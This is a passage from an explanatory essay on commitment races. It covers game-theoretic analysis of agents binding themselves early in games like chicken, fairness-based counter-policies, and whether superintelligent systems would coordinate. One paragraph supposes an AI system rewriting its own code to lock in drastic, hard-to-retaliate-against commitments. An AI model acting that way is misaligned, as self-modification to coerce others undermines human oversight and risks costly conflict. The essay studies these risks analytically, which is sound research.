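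In the comments on the post, Kokotajlo objects that this brings the race back. Agents would adopt extreme strategies to change what others become aware of, expecting them to revise their plans and give in. The reply is that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors from the beginning. That is true of the worked example, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's point about incentives. Openness lets agents fix commitments they made in ignorance, but their opponents can still gain by being firm.

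Another commenter notes that a crazy opponent is equivalent to an ordinary one that committed first. On that reading, c is the share of opponents who have already committed. Alice benefits from holding firm while they are in the minority, but opponents who reason the same way will also hold firm, so the share grows.

### Would sensible agents race at all?

Some people think that agents clever enough to do serious damage would see the disaster coming and avoid it. Kokotajlo compares a commitment race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot grows until one of them takes it, but each would rather take it just before the other does. Everyone in the race would benefit from learning more before committing, but each gains by committing slightly sooner than the rest.

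Kokotajlo also considers the objection that costly fights are rare among people. He answers that an AI system could make a drastic commitment by altering its own code, that others might find such a commitment easier to believe, and that some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against. He holds these views tentatively and says he is not certain the problem is a big one.

A better objection is that a sensible agent wouldn't reward the other party for moving first. It would settle on a fair outcome in advance and refuse any larger demand just often enough to make the demand unprofitable. In the running example, suppose the fair outcome is 30 each and the opponent has bound itself to go straight. If the agent also goes straight with probability r, the opponent gets 40 − 70r. This is less than 30 once r exceeds 1/7, so the opponent would have done better to swerve along with the agent. Against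 an opponent who would never change, the agent scores only about 4 points less per round than if it always yielded. If everybody expected this response, nobody would gain by racing to commit first.

The policy works best if both players have the same idea of what is fair. In the altered game, where player 2 gets 60 for going straight against a swerver, player 2 follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and goes straight in a quarter of rounds. Player 1 thinks 30 each is fair, so it goes straight in just over a third of the rounds in which player 2 does. They crash in about one round out of twelve, and player 1 averages about 20. Player 2 averages about 30, no more than it would get by always swerving, so it has no reason to insist. The losses are far smaller than in a war.

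But player 2 could likewise treat player 1's standard as unfair and punish player 1 for holding to it. Each would then be trying to shape the other's best reply, assuming the other will adapt, much as two LOLA agents do. The policy therefore prevents the race only among agents that have similar standards or at least respond to each other's.

Whether advanced agents would be like this is an open question. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), one participant says they have read no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would arrive at beliefs or notions of fairness that let them coordinate. Agreeing on the facts wouldn't be enough, because the two formulas for a fair split give different answers even when both parties know every payoff.

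*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) shows how hard it is to be confident that artificial superintelligence (ASI) can easily solve the problem. The post originally argued that an agent can easily resist the other party's influence by not simulating that party until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that, if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed solution can keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

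In chicken, the original advice would protect each player from being pushed into yielding, but two players who both refuse to look before committing can both end up bound to go straight. The narrower claim suits disputes over how to divide something, where demands of 51% and 51% clash only a little. It also suits a long series of rounds, in which two players who each insist on 51% of the turns need to crash in only one round out of fifty. In a single round of chicken the clash can't be kept small, because two players who have both bound themselves to go straight get −30 each.
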